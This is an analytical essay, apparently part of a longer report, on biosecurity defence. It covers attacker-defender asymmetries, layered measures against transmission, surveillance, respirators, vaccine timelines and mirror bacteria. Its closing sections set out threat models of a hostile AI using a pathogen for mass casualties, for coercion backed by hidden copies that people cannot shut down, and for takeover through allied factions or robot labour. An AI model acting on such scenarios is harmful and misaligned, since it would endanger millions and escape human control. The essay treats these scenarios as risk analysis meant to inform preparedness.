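*Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology* (Aveggio et al., RAND, August 2025) identifies five broad asymmetries between attackers and defenders and concludes that biology currently gives attackers a distinct advantage. The table follows the summary in *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (Turner, 2025).

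| Asymmetry | Why it matters | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Pathogens spread exponentially, while people have to discover, test, approve, make and deliver vaccines | Attackers |
| Cost | Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and staff cost billions | Attackers |
| Range of threats | Attackers can choose one of more than 1,500 known human pathogens, or a variant, while defenders have to prepare for all of them | Attackers |
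| Tolerance for failure | Attackers can fail and try again, while one failure by defenders could be catastrophic | Attackers |
| Access to tools and knowledge | Defenders have more money and equipment and can work openly | Defenders, for now |

The list doesn't show how large each advantage is. Defence costs far more than attack, but governments have far more money than most attackers, and COVID-19 cost the world trillions of dollars. Attackers can also tolerate only so many failures, since a failed plot can lead to arrests.

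The range of threats matters most for vaccines, which usually work against one pathogen or a few related ones. It matters much less for air filters, which catch particles whatever they contain. Garfinkel and Dafoe left open whether growing investment in biology would eventually favour defenders, as it can in software. Filters seem more likely to follow that pattern than vaccines, because defenders could complete a system of filters if they spent enough, but would still have to match each vaccine to its target.

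### Why partial measures can be enough

Epidemiologists describe how fast an outbreak grows with the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. The outbreak grows if R is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. When several measures work independently, their effects multiply:

R = R₀ × (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × …

where R₀ is the reproduction number without any measures, and each e is the share of transmission that one measure prevents. Starting from 4, two measures that each halve transmission bring R down to 1. The table shows an outbreak that begins with 100 infected people, ignoring any immunity they gain.

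| Measures that each halve transmission | R | New infections in the tenth round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | about 105 million |
| One | 2 | about 102,000 |
| Two | 1 | 100 |
| Three | 0.5 | fewer than 1 |

Defenders can therefore stop an outbreak even if each of their measures lets some transmission through. But the outbreak can keep growing if the measures are slightly too weak. If two measures each prevented 40% of transmission instead of half, R would be 1.44, and there would be about 3,800 new infections in the tenth round. A third measure of the same quality would reduce R to 0.86, and the outbreak would shrink.

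The measures also have to protect different people. Suppose two measures each fully protect the people who follow them, but only half the population follows each one. If people decide about each measure separately, a quarter of them follow neither, and R falls from 4 to 1. If the same half follow both, the other half have no protection and R falls only to 2.

### Noticing the outbreak

Most measures begin only after somebody notices the outbreak. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that during the COVID-19 pandemic, the virus showed up in sewage four to seven days before the matching surge in clinical cases. If infections double every five days, starting the response a week earlier means about 60% fewer people are infected when it begins.

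The United States has no operational system that continuously monitors biological threats across the country in real time. Between 2021 and 2024, it spent about $500 million on a sewage-monitoring network that covers roughly 47% of the population, but the network relies mainly on tests for known pathogens. Sequencing all the genetic material in a sample would also reveal unfamiliar organisms, but this costs much more and nobody does it on a national scale. An older system, BioWatch, has about 600 air samplers that look for particular agents an attacker might release. It takes 12 to 36 hours to produce a result, and it played no part in detecting COVID-19.

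AI could help here by learning what normal samples look like and flagging unusual ones. The Atlantic Council's biodefence commission wants the government to invest in this and in AI for diagnosis and for tracing a pathogen's origin. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten RAND exercises about an AI-generated virus. The 119 participants, who included officials, analysts and other experts, ranked better early warning as the most important capability to develop.

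Early warning fails if people can't act on it. The United States and South Korea both detected their first COVID-19 case on January 20, 2020. South Korea already had rules for approving tests in an emergency, and by mid-February it was running about 20,000 a day. It contained its first outbreak without a national lockdown. American laboratories could have made accurate tests, but regulators didn't let them use their own tests on patients until late February. Meanwhile, the only authorised test was giving invalid results. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues blame institutions for the difference, since both countries had the technology.

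A government may also keep quiet about an outbreak to protect its economy or reputation. International rules require countries to report an event to the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that it may be an international emergency, but nobody can enforce the rules.

### Staying apart

Isolation needs no new technology and starts to work the day people stay at home. Governments have recent experience of ordering it, though nobody knows how well people would comply a second time. It can't include everybody, because some people have to run power stations, treat water and deliver food.

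This exception could be enough to defeat it. *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a study for RAND by Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), estimates that the United States depends on about 16 million such "vital workers". It considers a scenario with a near-worst-case pathogen and a near-best-case response, in which officials act immediately, the public complies fully, and everyone except the vital workers avoids contact outside their household. Infections still double every 3.4 days, as they did in the Chinese province of Hubei after its first lockdowns in 2020. The disease reaches half the vital workers by day 79, about seven weeks before a vaccine is available to everyone on day 130.

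If nobody notices the outbreak and people carry on as usual, the disease reaches half the vital workers by day 44. Detecting the outbreak therefore delays that point by about five weeks, even without better equipment.

The scenario assumes that everyone who catches the disease dies, and Patel and colleagues aren't confident that such a pathogen is possible. They use it as a safety margin, since defences that could cope with it should also cope with something milder. But they are just as unrealistic in their optimism about the response, assuming that no vital worker stays at home out of fear or to look after a sick child, and that no official hesitates.

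To close the seven-week gap and keep vital services running, other measures would only have to slow the outbreak so that it doubled every 5.7 days instead of every 3.4. Going from one infected worker to eight million, half the workers, takes about 23 doublings. At the slower rate, the disease would not reach that many until about the time the vaccine arrived.

### Respirators and cleaner air

Patel and colleagues propose to close the gap with reusable rubber respirators and better air cleaning. Both work as soon as people start using them, and neither requires anybody to know what the pathogen is. The respirators filter the air that wearers breathe out as well as the air they breathe in, so they protect other people too. For a very risky workplace in the same scenario, the requirement is

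protection of the wearer × protection of others × air changes per hour ≥ 100,000

An "air change" here is any cleaning that removes or inactivates about 63% of the airborne pathogens in a room within an hour. Fresh air, filters and ultraviolet light can all provide it. In simulated work, some respirators cut what the wearer inhales about 200-fold. If they filter exhaled air equally well, the first two terms multiply to 40,000 (200 × 200), and 2.5 air changes an hour meet the requirement.

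Much depends on how well the respirators fit. Regulators assume only tenfold protection from this type, to allow for the roughly 5% that fit worst. With tenfold protection in each direction, the workplace would need 1,000 air changes an hour, far more than any ordinary building can provide. Air cleaning can therefore make up for slightly leaky respirators, but not for ones that people wear badly or take off to talk. Neither measure helps much when a worker goes home to an infected family.

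The equipment is cheap for a rich country. Buying it within a year would cost about $800 million for 16 million respirators and $1 billion for 10 million portable air cleaners, or roughly $5 per American. Spreading the purchase over three to five years would cost about half as much. These figures leave out storage and replacement, and the respirators' filters last only two to five years.

Patel and colleagues found no evidence that the United States has enough of either item. Stockpiled supplies could also reach workers too late. The national stockpile usually sends supplies only after a state asks for them, and the state then decides who gets them.

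Nobody has shown that the whole combination works outside a calculation. Patel and colleagues suggest testing it in isolated military barracks and comparing the spread of colds and flu there with the spread in unprotected barracks. The plan would need more work if those viruses still got through, and even if it stopped them, it might not stop a much more infectious disease.

### Treatments and vaccines

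Doctors can use an existing drug at once if it works against the new disease. Developing a new drug takes much longer, although AI is speeding up the first steps. According to Owens, Anthropic announced in August 2026 that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 different targets, an important step in drug development. Developers still have to show that such a protein is safe and effective in people.

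Vaccines have the same problem. Scientists can design the genetic code for an mRNA vaccine within hours of learning a pathogen's sequence, according to a 2026 article in War on the Rocks, a defence publication. Chinese scientists shared the sequence of the COVID-19 virus on January 10, 2020, but public vaccination with an mRNA vaccine didn't begin until December. Making enough for everyone took even longer. Design was already the fastest step in 2020, so an AI that did it instantly would save very little time.

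The 130 days in Patel and colleagues' scenario come from an American government goal of developing a vaccine within 100 days and supplying the whole population 30 days later. Patel and colleagues call the goal ambitious and warn that it may not be achievable. Scientists have failed to find an effective vaccine for some diseases, including HIV, after decades of work.

Factories are another weak point. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues criticise the United States for stockpiling finished medicines without securing the capacity to make new ones. They propose paying companies to keep about 10% of their laboratory and manufacturing capacity available for emergencies. Airlines have had a similar arrangement with the American military since 1951, and the military has called on their aircraft three times. In August 2025, however, the American health department cancelled nearly $500 million of mRNA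 vaccine projects.

### When the layers fail together

All these layers depend on people going to work. The 130-day vaccine timetable requires laboratories and factories to keep running, and they need electricity, deliveries and healthy staff. Patel and colleagues describe how food depends on fertiliser, fertiliser on electricity, electricity on fuel, fuel on transport, and transport on communications. If enough vital workers fell ill or stayed at home, the outbreak could stop vaccine production.

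Distrust can also make several defences fail together. Somebody who doesn't trust the government may refuse to be tested, wear a respirator, stay at home or be vaccinated, so the layers would leave the same people unprotected. An AI could encourage that distrust or hack the vaccine factories, but it would then be relying on manipulation or hacking as well as biology. That would make the attack more dangerous, but a weaker example of a single capability defeating the defences.

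Mirror bacteria are the main published example of how biology itself might make several defences fail at once. Many molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be made of the opposite forms. Nobody has created one, and it could not evolve from existing life. In December 2024, a group of scientists warned in the journal *Science* that people might eventually be able to make one, and that the results could be disastrous.

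Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules. According to the scientists' technical report, which IFLScience quotes, mirror bacteria "could broadly evade many immune defenses of humans, animals, and plants". Vaccines might fail too, because they work by training the immune system.

The organisms that normally eat or infect bacteria might not recognise mirror bacteria either. In the J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria*, biologist John Glass says he expects mirror bacteria to escape many of the natural processes that keep a species in check. They could then spread through soil, crops and animals. Because people could catch the infection from their surroundings, staying away from others would do little to protect them, and the reproduction number would no longer describe the danger.

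How completely the immune system would fail against mirror bacteria is uncertain. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) notes that some immune defences depend less on the handedness of molecules and might still respond. Nobody knows whether the cells that swallow and destroy ordinary bacteria could do the same to mirror bacteria.

Physical barriers don't share this weakness, because a filter catches a particle regardless of the handedness of its molecules. Patel and colleagues consider a pathogen that persists in the environment and conclude that filtered shelters and sealed suits could plausibly protect people from it. But they mainly recommend building and testing prototypes, so this layer barely exists. People would also have to grow food and repair power lines outside the shelters, perhaps for years.

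Prevention is therefore much more important for mirror bacteria than for an ordinary epidemic. Think Global Health describes a joint appeal by researchers, funders and policymakers not to create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. It adds that once the technology existed, an attacker who was motivated enough would be very hard to stop. In 2024 the scientists thought mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away, but AI has improved greatly since then and may have shortened that time.

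### Catastrophe and coercion

A pandemic can meet Sotala's definition of a catastrophe. COVID-19 killed about 20 million people, twice the number in that definition, although that was only about one in 400 of the world's population. Detection is still patchy, and even the United States seems to lack enough of the respirators and air cleaners that would help most. An AI that could get a pathogen worse than COVID-19 made and released might need no other exceptional skill to kill tens of millions of people, though getting it made is still the hardest part. Extinction would be much harder to cause, and RAND could neither rule it out nor show that it was likely.

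An AI could also use a biological weapon for coercion, but preparation would weaken the threat. In the earlier example of a threatened government, giving in made sense once resistance looked more than 55% likely to be fatal. If respirators and cleaner air cut that likelihood from 60% to 30%, the government should refuse. Providing a sample to prove that the weapon exists could also weaken the threat, because scientists could start designing a vaccine within hours.

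Most countries are poorly prepared for now, so a credible threat to release an engineered pathogen could plausibly win concessions. To make the threat credible, an AI system would also need bargaining skill and copies of itself that people couldn't find and switch off. Biological capability alone therefore falls just short of what coercion requires.

### Takeover and the workers an AI needs

A pathogen alone is not enough for a takeover, because a pandemic can kill officials and soldiers but doesn't put anyone else in charge. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, yet kings, bishops and town councils, or their successors, went on governing. Smallpox helped Cortés because he had soldiers and local allies ready to seize Tenochtitlan after the disease weakened it.

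An AI would also be attacking the people who keep it running. Its data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and its chips come from factories that rely on specialists and suppliers in many countries. Losing half the workers could stop much more than half of this work. If a control room needs four specialists at once, and each has a 50% chance of being ill with nobody to replace them, it can operate only about 6% of the time. An AI might survive for a while in a small data centre with its own power supply and a store of parts, but it would have no way to replace its chips.

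An AI that only threatened to release a pathogen would keep its workers alive, and could use the time to become less dependent on them. A government or armed faction allied with the AI could also guard its data centres, run its power stations and occupy what was left of other countries. But the AI would have to protect these allies from the disease. Preparing vaccines or equipment for many thousands of people beforehand would be hard to hide, and the allies might wonder what would happen to them once the AI no longer needed their help.

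An AI would no longer depend on human workers if robots could run mines, power stations and chip factories without people. A pandemic would then do the AI very little harm, and the robots might have enough force to control the survivors. Patel and colleagues recommend studying whether vital services could be automated, so that fewer people would have to work in person during an outbreak. Automation would protect people against most pandemics, but it would also remove one of the main reasons for a hostile AI not to start one.
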